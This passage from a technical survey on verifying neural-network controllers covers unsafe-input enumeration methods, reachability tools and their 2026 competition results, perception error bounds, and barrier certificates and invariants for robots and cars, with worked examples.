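Kyle Matoba and François Fleuret published an exact method in 2020. It relies on a ReLU network being linear wherever each ReLU stays in one of its two cases. Within each such piece of the input region, the inequalities that define Y become linear inequalities on the input, so the violating inputs form a polytope, a shape with flat sides. Listing the polytopes of all pieces gives Γ exactly, but there can be as many pieces as combinations of ReLU cases.

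*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses linear bounds instead of exact pieces. For example, suppose the small network from the previous section, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), takes inputs between −1 and 1, and outputs of 0.5 or more are forbidden. The violating inputs are then those from −1 to −0.5 and from 0.5 to 1.

The lower bound y ≥ x proves that every x from 0.5 to 1 violates the property. These inputs form an under-approximation, a set that contains only violating inputs but may miss some, and here it misses half of them. The upper bound y ≤ 1 rules out no inputs, so the over-approximation is the whole interval. Once PREMAP splits the interval at zero, both bounds become exact and PREMAP finds both parts of the interval that violate the property.

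With several inputs, the linear bounds can follow a slanted boundary, which boxes can only approximate with steps. PREMAP uses random samples to estimate which part of the region has the largest gap between its approximation and Γ, and splits that part next. The samples only guide the splitting, so they do not weaken the proof that an under-approximation contains only violating inputs. However, the share of Γ that the under-approximation covers is estimated from samples.

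An under-approximation gives engineers a list of confirmed faults and a lower bound on the violation rate. They need an over-approximation to prove that at most 3% of a region is unsafe, or to build a monitor that catches every unsafe input. An over-approximation can be much faster to compute. On Dubin's rejoin, a task in which one aircraft joins another in formation, PREMAP took 590 seconds and 677 polytopes to build an under-approximation covering 75% of the target set. It took 42 seconds and 43 polytopes to build an over-approximation that enclosed the whole set with about 24% extra volume.

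### Mapping them by sampling

ε-ProVe, by Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, draws random inputs from a box and runs the network on each. If all are safe, it labels the box safe, and if all violate the property, it labels the box unsafe. Otherwise it splits the box, down to a minimum size.

If less than 99.5% of a box is safe, the chance that n random inputs from it are all safe is below 0.995ⁿ, which is 0.1% for n = 1,379. Each additional box is another chance of a wrong label, so the team draws 3,500 inputs per box. For up to 10,000 boxes, this gives 99.9% confidence that at least 99.5% of every box labelled safe is safe. The unsafe inputs, up to 0.5% of a box, could still form one compact region in which the robot always fails.

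The team tested ε-ProVe on two robot navigation policies with 22 inputs each. For one policy, it took a minute to label 64.7% of the input region safe, in 545 boxes. Of a million random samples from the region, 67.6% were safe, so ε-ProVe missed about three percentage points of safe inputs. For the other policy, it labelled the entire region safe in 0.4 seconds, and VeriNet, a verifier that gives proofs, confirmed the result.

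ε-ProVe can break a region into thousands of boxes, which are hard to interpret. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, designed RF-ProVe to return fewer:

1. It runs the network on 20,000 random inputs and records which of them violate the property.
2. It trains many small decision trees on different random selections of these inputs. A decision tree is a series of questions such as "is the distance ahead below 0.4 m?", so each path through it describes a box.
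3. It keeps the boxes in which every recorded input violates the property.
4. Unless a box already holds enough of these inputs, it draws new ones from the box and discards the box if any of them is safe.

The last step matters. Without it, 3.4% of the volume that RF-ProVe returned for Dubin's rejoin was wrong, against 0.3% with it.

For 99.9% confidence and at most 0.5% error, the paper's formula gives 1,379 samples per box. That is enough for one box, but among thousands of candidates a few bad ones could pass. Doubling the number of samples would keep 99.9% confidence for a thousand candidates together.

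Both papers also prove a minimum coverage, assuming the target set consists of boxes whose sides are at least k times the method's smallest side length. For d inputs, the guaranteed coverage is ((k − 2)/k)ᵈ. With k = 10, this is 64% for two inputs but less than 1% for 22, so the measured coverage is usually more informative than the theorem.

### How the four methods compare

The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues compares the methods by coverage and error. Coverage is the share of the target set that the returned pieces contain. Error is the share of the returned volume that lies outside the target set. If the violating inputs have a volume of 100, and a method returns boxes with a total volume of 80, including a volume of 2 that is safe, then coverage is 78% and error is 2.5%.

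The table shows results for VCAS, a group of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, and for Dubin's rejoin. The number of pieces and the survey's figures both come from the RF-ProVe paper.

| Task | Method | Coverage | Error | Time | Pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact enumeration | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s | 131 |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s | 15 |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 s | 122 |
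| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s | 15 |
| Dubin's rejoin | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s | 1,002 |
| Dubin's rejoin | ε-ProVe | 85.02% | 0.3% | 260 s | 4,929 |
| Dubin's rejoin | RF-ProVe | 90.08% | 0.3% | 66 s | 136 |

Exact enumeration could not handle the Dubin's rejoin network, which has two hidden layers of 256 units. Only RF-ProVe reached the target of 90% coverage there. ε-ProVe ran into memory problems. PREMAP produced 1,002 pieces, which suggests that it stopped at the 1,000-iteration limit Zhang and colleagues use in their own tests, so a longer run might have covered more. On a simulated moon landing, RF-ProVe was slower than ε-ProVe (59 seconds against 12) but returned fewer boxes (42 against 440).

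The survey describes these results as coverage of the unsafe set, but the benchmark properties only identify the inputs for which a policy chooses a particular action, which may not be dangerous. The calculation is the same either way.

For a map of unsafe inputs, the missing 10% is a bigger problem than the 0.3% error, because unsafe inputs missing from the map would be treated as safe, while safe inputs wrongly marked unsafe only cause needless caution. A cautious team could instead map the safe inputs and treat everything else as unsafe. Gaps in that map would only reduce performance, but unsafe inputs wrongly marked safe would be dangerous.

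### Why the violation rate is not a failure probability

The violation rate ignores how often the machine encounters each input, so it is not in general an upper bound on the probability of failure, although Corsi and colleagues call it one.

A hospital delivery robot might have two faults. The first is that it turns the wrong way when obstacles stand close on all sides. These situations make up 10% of the input space by volume, but only one trip in a thousand leads to them. The second is that it passes too close to a particular door frame. This fault covers only 0.1% of the volume, but every trip goes through that door. The first fault is therefore a hundred times larger by volume, while the second occurs on a thousand times as many trips.

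Corsi and colleagues compared the states that a policy visited in 10,000 runs of CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, with the violating inputs that ProVe found. The policy rarely visited the regions containing those inputs, so the violation rate overstates the risk. It would have understated the risk if the policy had usually visited those regions.

With many sensors, most of the input region's volume may not correspond to any real scene. Neighbouring laser beams often hit the same wall and return similar distances. If 11 distances vary independently over their full range, fewer than one combination in a thousand has every pair of neighbours differing by at most a fifth of that range. A violation rate over such a region mostly measures how the policy acts on readings that no real room would produce.

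Engineers can instead weight each input by how often it occurs. If p(x) is the probability density of visited states within X, the weighted rate is the integral of p(x) over Γ. They estimate it by recording states from many runs and calculating the share on which the policy acts unsafely. The estimate doesn't require a map, but a map shows which region each unsafe decision belongs to, so engineers can repair the most visited regions first.

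The weighted rate is only as reliable as the recorded runs, and retraining the policy or moving the robot to another building changes which states the robot visits. The runs can also miss rare visits. If none of 10,000 independent runs enters a region, the chance of entering it could still be about 0.03% per run. Volume does not depend on recorded runs, so it can reveal a large unsafe region that the robot has not yet reached. Neither number is the probability that a run ends in a crash, which also depends on what happens after the unsafe action.

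### From a map to a repair

A runtime monitor could use the map to check inputs during operation. Corsi and colleagues calculated that the Panda arm takes about 0.01 seconds to move by two degrees. Searching the whole list of violating boxes took less time than that, so the monitor could check every input without delaying the arm. With a violation rate of about 12%, the search would take 1.02 seconds, which is too slow, although a faster search method might help.

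Engineers can also start extra training runs in failure-prone regions or add violating inputs to the training data. Retraining can create new faults elsewhere, so they have to recompute the map. Another option is a recovery behaviour, such as stopping and backing away, that takes over when the robot enters a mapped region. Such rules are easier to write for a few dozen boxes than for several thousand.

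Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*, used enumerated regions to correct a robot's actions. A control barrier function h is positive inside a set of safe states and zero on its boundary. The controller may only choose actions for which

dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0,

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly, but at the boundary it may not fall at all, so the robot stays in the set.

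In this work, h is the squared distance to a detected obstacle minus a squared safe distance. At each step, an optimiser finds the smallest change to the policy's speed and turning rate that satisfies the condition. If the policy's action already satisfies it, the optimiser leaves the action unchanged.

To find the unsafe regions, the team recorded the states and actions that led to collisions during training. They defined an input region around each state by hand, mapped its unsafe parts with ε-ProVe and removed these from the safe set. With the correction, neither a TurtleBot3 nor a water-monitoring boat collided in 100 simulated trajectories. On a real TurtleBot3, the collision rate fell from 24.9% to zero and the success rate rose from 72.7% to 100%, averaged over ten trajectories. This sample is small enough that a robot that still collided on 24.9% of trajectories would complete all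 ten without a collision about 6% of the time.

The experiments compare the policy with and without the whole correction, so they do not show how much the enumerated regions contributed. A barrier function that keeps a fixed distance from detected obstacles might do equally well. The regions affect the correction only through the safe distance, which is the larger of a hand-set threshold and the squared distance from the robot to the centre of an unsafe region. As printed, the formula makes the safe distance grow as the robot moves away from the unsafe region, which may be a mistake.

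The paper also states that the set left after removing the unsafe regions is a valid safe set for a barrier function, but enumeration cannot establish this. The set is valid only if, at every point on its boundary, the robot has an action that keeps it inside. Enumeration finds only inputs for which the policy chooses a bad action. Finding states from which every action leads to a collision also requires a model of how the robot moves.

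## Proofs over a limited time for the policy and machine together

Reachability analysis proves properties of the policy and the plant model together. It computes the reachable set, meaning all states the closed loop can be in at a given time from a given set of initial states, and checks whether that set contains a forbidden state. Manganaris and colleagues note that software engineers use the same idea to show that a program never deadlocks.

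In practice, tools compute an over-approximation of the reachable set, so a proof covers every real run within the horizon, as long as the plant model is right.

### One step of the cruise-control benchmark

For each control step, a reachability tool carries out four operations:

1. It takes the set of states the closed loop can be in when the step begins.
2. It bounds the actions that the policy can choose in those states, using the methods for single decisions.
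3. It propagates the states and actions through the plant model, which gives the states the machine can be in during the step and at its end.
4. It checks whether any of these states are forbidden. If none are, the set at the end of the step becomes the start of the next one.

In the cruise-control benchmark, the following car starts 79 to 100 m behind a lead car that then brakes. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give the plant model. For a car with speed v and acceleration a, the rates of change are

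v′ = a and a′ = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v²,

where c is the acceleration command. The last term is air drag. The car responds to a command with a delay and covers about 63% of the change in half a second. The policy sets c for the following car, and the lead car has c = −2 m/s².

At the start, the lead car is faster by 1.8 to 2.2 m/s and neither car is accelerating. The gap therefore grows by 0.18 to 0.22 m in the first tenth of a second, to between 79.18 and 100.22 m. (Acceleration during the step changes these figures by only a millimetre or two.)

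Suppose the tool finds that the policy's command lies between −1 and 0.5 m/s² for all of these starts. The following car's acceleration after the step is then roughly between −0.2 and 0.1 m/s². This acceleration has hardly affected the car's speed or the gap yet, so the policy's influence only appears over the next few steps. The smallest possible gap is 79 m, well above the required minimum of about 52 m, so the first step is safe.

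The full property requires the gap to stay at or above the minimum for the car's current speed throughout the first five seconds, from every permitted start. All four tools in the 2026 competition proved it: immrax in 0.1 seconds, JuliaReach in 0.5, CROWN-Reach in 2.9 and CORA in 3.2. CROWN-Reach reached no verdict in the comparison by Akinwande and colleagues, so its result probably depends on the version or settings. The proof is weak evidence that the policy is safe, because a car that merely holds its speed also passes.

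### Why the computed sets grow too large

Over-approximation errors can make a tool's result inconclusive. In a closed loop, these errors compound because each step starts from the enlarged set that the previous step produced.

One cause is that the tool does not track how the action depends on the state. Suppose a robot should drive along a line and starts up to 1 m to either side of it. At each step, its policy moves it back toward the line by half its offset. The true range of offsets shrinks from ±1 m to ±0.5 m after one step and to ±3 cm after five.

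A tool that stores only ranges records that the offset is between −1 and 1 m and the correction between −0.5 and 0.5 m. It has to allow every combination of the two, including a robot on the far right that moves further right. It therefore calculates a range of ±1.5 m after one step and ±7.6 m after five, even though the policy steers the robot back to the line.

Linear bounds restore the link between the correction and x. If they show that the correction is always within 1 cm of −x/2, the tool calculates a range of ±51 cm after one step and about ±5 cm after five. CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds like these with its calculation for the plant.

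Errors also come from the shape the tool uses to store a set. The simplest is a box, with one range for each state variable. Suppose the true set is a square that turns by 45 degrees at each step. (The position and speed of a weight on a spring turn in a similar way.) After eight steps the square is back where it started. But if the tool replaces the set with an upright box around it after every turn, the box becomes √2 times as wide each time. By the eighth step it is 16 times as wide as the square and has 256 times its area.

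A zonotope avoids this error. It consists of a centre c and several arrows g₁ to gₘ, called generators, and contains all points

c + β₁g₁ + … + βₘgₘ, with each β between −1 and 1.

A tool can rotate a zonotope exactly by rotating its centre and generators, and it can apply any linear plant model exactly in the same way. But if it cuts a zonotope in two, the pieces are generally not zonotopes, so it has to enclose each one in a larger zonotope, which adds error. Cutting a box along one of its variables adds no such error, because the pieces are also boxes.

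Taylor models are useful when the plant model is nonlinear. A Taylor model of a function f consists of a polynomial p and an interval I such that f(x) lies in p(x) + I for every x in a stated domain. For example, a robot with speed v and heading θ moves sideways at a rate of v × sin θ. For headings between −0.5 and 0.5 radians, sin θ has a Taylor model with polynomial θ − θ³/6 and interval [−0.0003, 0.0003]. The polynomial records how later states depend on the initial state, so only the small interval adds the kind of error that boxes cause.

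As with single decisions, tools can also split the starting set and analyse each piece separately, which works best with few state variables.

### Measuring how the error compounds

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) compares a set-based tool, NNV 2.0, with a tighter method. In the test, a neural network steers a rover that drives at 1 m/s near an obstacle with a radius of 1 m. The rover's estimate of its position may be wrong by up to half a metre in each direction.

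The method assigns each state x and time t a value V(x, t), the smallest distance to the obstacle during the rest of the run if the errors are as harmful as possible. At the end of the horizon, V is the current distance. The program then steps backwards in time and updates V at every point of a grid. The result is a map of the starting states from which the rover may collide, which are those where V is zero or negative.

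NNV's unsafe region was 1.86 times as large as the grid method's for a horizon of half a second, 2.38 times for one second and 3.17 times for two and a half seconds. In this test, NNV had to replace its set with a single box at every step, so the ratios may not apply to tools that keep more detailed shapes. The grid method also relies on bounds for the network's output, so the exact unsafe region could be smaller than either result.

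The grid method is limited to systems with few state variables. With 100 points per variable, the rover's three variables require a million grid points, but a drone model with twelve variables would require 10²⁴.

### What four tools could prove in 2026

ARCH-COMP has a category for neural network controllers in a closed loop. In July 2026, the organisers ran four tools on 12 benchmarks, using the same computer. The table shows some of the results.

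| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Proof, 3.2 s | Proof, 2.9 s | Proof, 0.1 s | Proof, 0.5 s |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | Proof, 412 s | Proof, 135 s | Not listed | No proof |
| Robot navigation, set-based training | Proof, 2.3 s | Proof, 22 s | Proof, 33 s | Proof, 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) | Proof, 33 s | Proof, 3,466 s | Not listed | No verdict |
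| Single pendulum | Proof, 4.1 s | Proof, 0.6 s | Counterexample | Proof, 4.1 s |
| Double pendulum, looser limits | No verdict | Proof, 67 s | Not listed | Proof, 825 s |
| Double pendulum, tighter limits | Counterexample | Counterexample | Not listed | Counterexample |
| Spacecraft docking | No verdict | Not listed | Not listed | No verdict |

The navigation benchmark compares two ways of training a policy to drive a robot around a square obstacle and be in a goal area after six seconds. The first policy was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which updates the network using individual states, and the second with a method that uses sets of nearby states. CORA proved both policies correct, but it took 412 seconds for the first, where it had to keep splitting the starting set, and 2.3 seconds for the second. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 640 pieces for the first policy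 and 25 for the second. A team that wants a proof may gain more from changing the training than from changing the verifier.

Docking was harder. A small spacecraft approaches another one, and its speed limit falls as the distance shrinks:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance,

in metres and seconds. Reinforcement learning produced the policy, which has two hidden layers of 256 units. CORA's computed set grew out of control before the 40-second horizon ended, although the simulated runs looked stable. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the curved shape of the speed limit. The starting set leaves little room for error as well. In its closest corner, 99 m away, the spacecraft may start at 0.396 m/s, and the limit there is 0.403 m/s. JuliaReach found a proof once the range of starting speeds was halved.

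Most tools also failed to verify the pole-balancing task CartPole. After eight seconds, the policy must hold the cart and pole almost perfectly still. It acts every 0.02 seconds, so errors compound over 500 steps. CORA proved the property only after its developers cut the range of each of the four starting values to 40%, which leaves about 2.6% (0.4⁴) of the original volume. CROWN-Reach's results list a benchmark called "Balancing", which is probably CartPole, as undecided.

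A proof can be of little use if it covers only a much smaller set of starting states. For the quadrotor, JuliaReach could neither prove nor disprove the property with starting positions and speeds of up to ±0.4, but it proved the property for ±0.004. Because six of these values vary, the smaller set has a trillionth of the volume. CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the property for the full set, although CROWN-Reach split it into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour.

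The tools give different results for the pendulum because they model the policy's timing differently. In the benchmark, the network chooses an action every 0.05 seconds and the motor holds it until the next one. immrax only supports a network that reacts continuously, and under that assumption the pendulum does not reach the required angles in time. A proof therefore depends on how often the policy runs, and a slower computer on the real machine could invalidate it.

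Proofs also depend on assumptions about people. In a benchmark for aircraft collision avoidance, neural networks advise a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot can follow the advice more or less sharply. For an initial descent of 22.5 feet per second, CORA proved that the aircraft stay apart if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, but it found a counterexample when the pilot chose the most dangerous one.

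Every benchmark except docking and the full CartPole problem received a verdict from at least one tool, with simplified pilots in the aircraft case. But the networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and twelve inputs. Reinforcement learning is the stated training method for only two of the twelve benchmarks, docking and navigation. In at least six others, the networks learned to imitate an existing controller. The competition therefore provides less evidence about reinforcement learning than its size suggests.

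Progress has also been slow. The organisers reused all 12 benchmarks from 2025, and the verdicts hardly changed. The main improvement was speed. JuliaReach's proof for the double pendulum took 14 minutes, down from 40.

### Near-perfect reward with 27 verified steps

Researchers can compare policies that all earn high rewards by the number of steps a tool can verify for each. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) compares CartPole policies this way, using policies that are decision trees. Each path through such a tree ends in one action, so the tool can split a box of states exactly into smaller boxes with one action each, and it doesn't need to bound the output of a network.

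In their version of CartPole, a run fails if the pole tilts by more than 12 degrees or the cart leaves its track. The policy earns one point for every step until then, up to 500. A high average may not be good evidence of safety, even though this reward covers the safety property completely.

The team selected six policies that averaged at least 490 points and tried to prove that each one stays safe for 200 steps, or four seconds. They could not prove it for any of them. For one policy, the proof reached only 27 steps, about half a second.

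A proof may cover only a short time because of over-approximation, even if the policy does not fail soon afterwards. When the team split the relevant part of the starting set into 16 pieces for some other policies, the proofs for all the pieces went past the original stopping point in 16 of 21 cases. For two of the six policies, however, simulation found starting states that lead to a failure within 200 steps. For one of these two, only 12 of 100 million random starts did so, so a test with 1,000 runs would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of finding such a start.

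A failure this rare would be negligible for a toy that balances a pole, but a large fleet of vehicles could encounter it regularly. The proof attempt shows where to look for the failure, while the average reward does not.

### Retraining a policy from its counterexamples

VESPA also uses failed proofs to improve the policy. The tool computes reachable sets until one contains a forbidden state. In CartPole, for example, a state in which the pole has already fallen is of little use for training, because no action can help any more. The tool therefore uses its record of earlier actions to trace the forbidden part of the set back ten steps, to a region from which the current policy appears to lead to failure.

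Half of the new training runs start in such regions and half start normally, so that the policy can still handle ordinary situations. The tool then verifies the retrained policy and keeps it only if the proof reaches at least as far as before. This check guards against repairs that create new faults elsewhere, at least within the verified horizon.

The team compared VESPA with an otherwise identical procedure in which all training runs start normally:

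| Result | Before | VESPA | Same procedure without counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: average number of verified steps | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| CartPole: average reward out of 500 | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| MountainCar: runs that ended with a full proof | 0 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |

In CartPole, retraining and keeping the policies that passed verification also produced about three quarters of the gain in verified steps without counterexamples. The counterexamples mainly saved time, since VESPA needed two rounds of training to reach about 85 verified steps and the procedure without counterexamples needed ten. The final difference might be larger than the table shows, because 40 of VESPA's 48 runs ended when the verifier ran out of memory, compared with 26 of the other procedure's runs. No run produced a proof for all 200 steps.

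The fall in reward means that the repaired policies failed earlier on average in 500-step tests, even though the tool could prove more of their first steps safe. The median reward was still 492, so a minority of policies became much worse. König and colleagues suggest that this happened because the new training runs ended at step 200. A team should therefore retrain and test over the whole period the machine will operate, even if the proof covers only part of it.

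Results were better on MountainCar, where a car with a weak engine must swing back and forth in a valley to reach the top of a hill. The property requires it to arrive within 200 steps, which is a deadline rather than a safety property in the strict sense. With the starting positions divided into 16,384 pieces, the tool could prove success for 55.7% of the pieces on average before retraining. With VESPA, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof for every starting position, and the average reward rose from 84 to 92.

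The choice of shape depends on the task. The team used boxes for CartPole, where the decision tree cuts the sets often, and zonotopes for MountainCar, where position and speed depend strongly on each other. For both tasks, the tool rounded every bound outwards, so the proofs allow for floating-point errors.

These results come from simulated tasks with at most four state variables and an exactly known plant model. Repairing a policy with counterexamples from a verifier is not limited to trees, since König and colleagues cite earlier methods that do this for neural networks. But long proofs are harder for neural networks because they have no simple boundaries along which to split a set.

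### Adding errors from cameras and lidar

The proofs described so far assume that the policy receives the true state of the machine or an estimate with known error limits. A camera or lidar produces thousands of values that depend on light, weather and surroundings, and no equation predicts them all. One solution is to leave the images out of the proof and bound only the error in the position that the perception network estimates from them.

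Lin and colleagues studied an aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 m of the centre line. A network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from images, and a simple formula turns the estimates into steering. The team proved that the aircraft stays on the runway for 20 seconds if every estimation error remains within limits that contain 99.68% of the errors in a test set. The proof failed with limits that contain 99.7%, but changing two numbers in the steering formula made the aircraft safe again.

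These percentages apply to single images. If errors in successive images were independent, almost half of all 200-image runs would have at least one error outside the 99.68% limits. Real errors in successive images are rarely independent, so the true share could be quite different. A guarantee for a whole run requires limits that cover every image in it.

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can provide bounds on perception error. Suppose engineers record 99 runs and note the largest perception error in each. If a new run comes from the same conditions, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest recorded value. The method requires no assumption about the shape of the error distribution.

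A single limit on perception error for the whole run is often too cautious, because perception is much worse in some places than in others. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the state space into regions and calculates a separate limit for each. It splits the permitted failure probability among the regions. With three regions, for example, the limits might be allowed to fail in 1%, 1% and 3% of runs, so at least one fails in at most 5% of runs.

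A reachability tool then treats these limits as certain. Whenever the state is in a region, the tool allows for any perception error within that region's limit. The limits hold in at least 95% of runs, and in those runs the machine stays in the computed sets.

Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) extended the method in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* and applied it to MountainCar with a camera and to a small racing car with lidar and a fixed steering rule. In MountainCar, one network estimates the car's position from blurred images and another chooses the action. They used 500 simulated runs to choose the regions and 1,500 to calculate the limits. With seven regions, the computed sets were about 21% smaller in total than with the best existing method, which varies the limit over time instead, but with only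 two regions they were much larger.

The improvement lengthened the calculation for 90 steps from about 48 hours with the older method to 256 hours with seven regions, even though the policy has only two hidden layers of 16 units. Much of the extra time comes from sets that straddle several regions, because the tool has to track each part separately. In 2,000 further runs, the errors stayed within the regional limits in 94.7% to 96.1% of cases, depending on the set of limits, which is close to the intended 95%.

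If the computed sets contain no forbidden states, the chance of a failure within the horizon is at most 5%. The true chance may be much lower, since an error beyond the limits need not cause a failure. But the guarantee has several conditions:

- The plant model must be correct.
- New runs must have the same mix of starting states and perception errors as the recorded ones. The MountainCar guarantee covers blurred images because the recorded runs contained them, but it would not cover fog.
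- The policy must stay the same, because a retrained policy visits different states and so sees different images.

A permitted failure probability of 5% is far too high for a car, and lowering it takes a lot of data. The ranking argument gives a finite limit only with at least 1/α − 1 recorded runs, where α is the permitted failure probability. For a probability of 1 in 100,000, engineers would need at least 99,999 runs even with a single region.

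### When the policy reads the image directly

Some policies map pixels directly to actions, so there is no position estimate to bound. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces the camera with a neural network that generates an image from the state. The image generator, the policy and the plant model then form a closed loop that a reachability tool can analyse.

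Earlier generators received random numbers along with the state, to make their images more varied. A verifier has to cover every value of these numbers, including combinations that produce images unlike anything the camera would record. The new generator uses only the state. In four tasks with reinforcement learning policies, this change made the computed range of the robustness value 1.9 to 69 times narrower.

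One task is braking in the driving simulator CARLA. A car has to stop behind a stationary vehicle without hitting it or leaving a gap of more than 3.5 m, and the proof covers 20 steps, or two seconds. Interval bounds took 0.13 seconds to compute per starting box but left the robustness uncertain by almost 2 m on average. The tightest method reduced the uncertainty to about 0.2 m but took 149 seconds. The team chose linear bounds, which took 1.9 seconds and left an uncertainty of about 0.6 m, because a full analysis requires thousands of these calculations.

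To use these calculations well, the team first simulates 1,000 runs to estimate the boundary between success and failure. The program splits starting boxes on that boundary to separate successful starts from failing ones. It splits other undecided boxes along the variable that changes the policy's actions most. For CartPole, this reduced the undecided share of the starting set from 21.88% to 8.18% within the same 800 seconds. As in PREMAP, the simulations only guide the splitting, so they do not weaken the proof.

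The resulting proof applies to the loop with the image generator and does not limit how far the generator may differ from the camera. In the braking task, runs with generated images deviated from runs with recorded CARLA images by 4.45% of the state range on average. In the other three tasks, the deviation was below 1%. These are measurements from 20 starting states per task, so a real image could still make the policy brake too late in a situation the proof covers.

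## Proofs with no time limit

A car trip has no fixed length, so a proof that covers five seconds leaves most of it unchecked. To cover all of it, engineers look for an invariant, a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside. An invariant proves safety if it meets three conditions:

1. Every permitted starting state lies inside it.
2. From every state inside it, one step leads to another state inside it.
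3. It contains no forbidden state.

The machine starts inside the set and no step can take it out, so it stays inside for any number of steps. One check covers every step, whereas reachability analysis computes a new set for each one.

The difficulty is finding the invariant set, which must exclude states from which a crash is already unavoidable. For car following, "the cars have not collided" is not an invariant because it includes such states. If the lead car holds its speed, the emergency-stop condition from the first section excludes them. It requires twice the strongest braking times the gap to be at least the square of the closing speed. Under full braking, both sides of this inequality shrink at the same rate, so a car that satisfies it can always keep satisfying it. Whether a particular policy brakes in time to do so needs a separate check.

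### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate describes an invariant through a function B that assigns a number to every state. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems*, give the conditions for a machine that moves in discrete steps. If s′ is the state that follows s under the policy, then

- B(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state,
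- B(s) > 0 for every forbidden state,
- B(s′) ≤ (1 − λ) · B(s) for every state, with a constant λ above 0 and at most 1.

By the third condition, B(s′) cannot be positive if B(s) is zero or negative. The states with B ≤ 0 therefore form an invariant.

Suppose the robot in the earlier example, which halves its sideways offset x at every step, starts within 1 m of the line and must never be more than 1.5 m away. Then B(x) = x² − 1 is a barrier certificate. It is at most zero at every allowed starting offset and positive at every forbidden offset. After a step its value is x²/4 − 1, which is never more than half of x² − 1, so the third condition holds with λ = ½.

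A Lyapunov function is a related certificate for stability, meaning that the machine settles at a target. Its value is smallest at the target and falls with every step taken from any other state, as x² does here. Because the value never rises, the states where it is below a fixed number also form an invariant.

For most learned policies, nobody can write down such a function by hand, so researchers train a second neural network to serve as B. Training only tests the conditions at sampled states. The network may violate them at other states, and a single violation invalidates the induction, so a verifier has to check the trained certificate at every state. If the verifier finds counterexamples, researchers add them to the training data, then retrain the network and check it again. Zhi and colleagues needed three rounds on average, with about 1,800 counterexamples per round.

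Their verifier checks a grid of states and covers the states in between by using a limit on how fast the functions can change. For example, if B(s′) − B(s) changes by at most 10 per unit of distance, and every state is within 0.01 of a grid point, then a margin of 0.1 at the grid points is enough. Like the grid method for reachability, this is practical only for machines with few state variables.

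In continuous time, the third condition concerns the rate of change of B, which is undefined at the kinks in a ReLU network. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) notes that the traditional conditions do not apply to such networks. An earlier method does handle them, but its most computationally demanding step is listing the combinations of linear pieces that meet at the edge of the invariant.

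### Proving a rule first, then checking the network

Engineers can avoid learning a certificate if they already know a rule for safe control, such as a control envelope. The envelope specifies which actions are allowed in each state and leaves the choice among them open.

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, explain the method with a deliberately simple car. It is at position p > 0 on a line and must never reach zero or below. The controller sets the velocity v directly and may have to wait up to T seconds before it can change it. By then the car has moved at most to p + Tv, so the envelope allows exactly the velocities with

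p + Tv > 0.

With T = 0.5 s and p = 2 m, any velocity above −4 m/s is allowed.

Differential dynamic logic can express both the controller's choices and the car's continuous motion. In words, the formula to prove is that if p > 0 at the start, then p > 0 after any number of rounds in which the controller picks an allowed velocity and the car moves for at most T seconds. The invariant is p > 0. A person guides the proof, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X checks it.

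The proof holds for every controller that satisfies the envelope, including a neural network. A method called VerSAILLE uses this to reduce safety over unlimited time to a check on single decisions, which is whether the network's output v satisfies p + Tv > 0 for every p > 0. With T = 0.5 s, a network that computes v = −p passes, because p − 0.5p is positive. One that always returns −1 m/s fails whenever p is 0.5 m or less. After retraining the network, engineers only have to repeat this check, because the proof about the physics still holds.

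For real cars, the envelope contains squared speeds, which ordinary network verifiers cannot handle. The tool NCubeV bounds these squared terms above and below with straight lines, passes the resulting linear queries to an ordinary verifier, and tests any counterexamples against the exact formula. For ReLU networks it is sound and complete, and it can list all unsafe regions instead of stopping at the first.

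*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* tried this on a cruise-control network with four layers of 64 units. About 3% of the inputs led to unsafe actions, some of which caused crashes. The team retrained the network twice, starting about 13% of the runs in the unsafe regions. NCubeV then proved in 124 seconds that the network was safe for trips of any length, except in a small region with gaps of up to 8 cm, which a backup brake would have to cover. The reachability tool NNV took 711 seconds to prove that the network was safe for a tenth of a second, and only for 0.009% of the states.

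This test was easier than real driving, however, because the lead car never changes speed and the maximum braking is set to 100, which in metres per second squared is about ten times what a real car can achieve.

### A highway policy that failed the check

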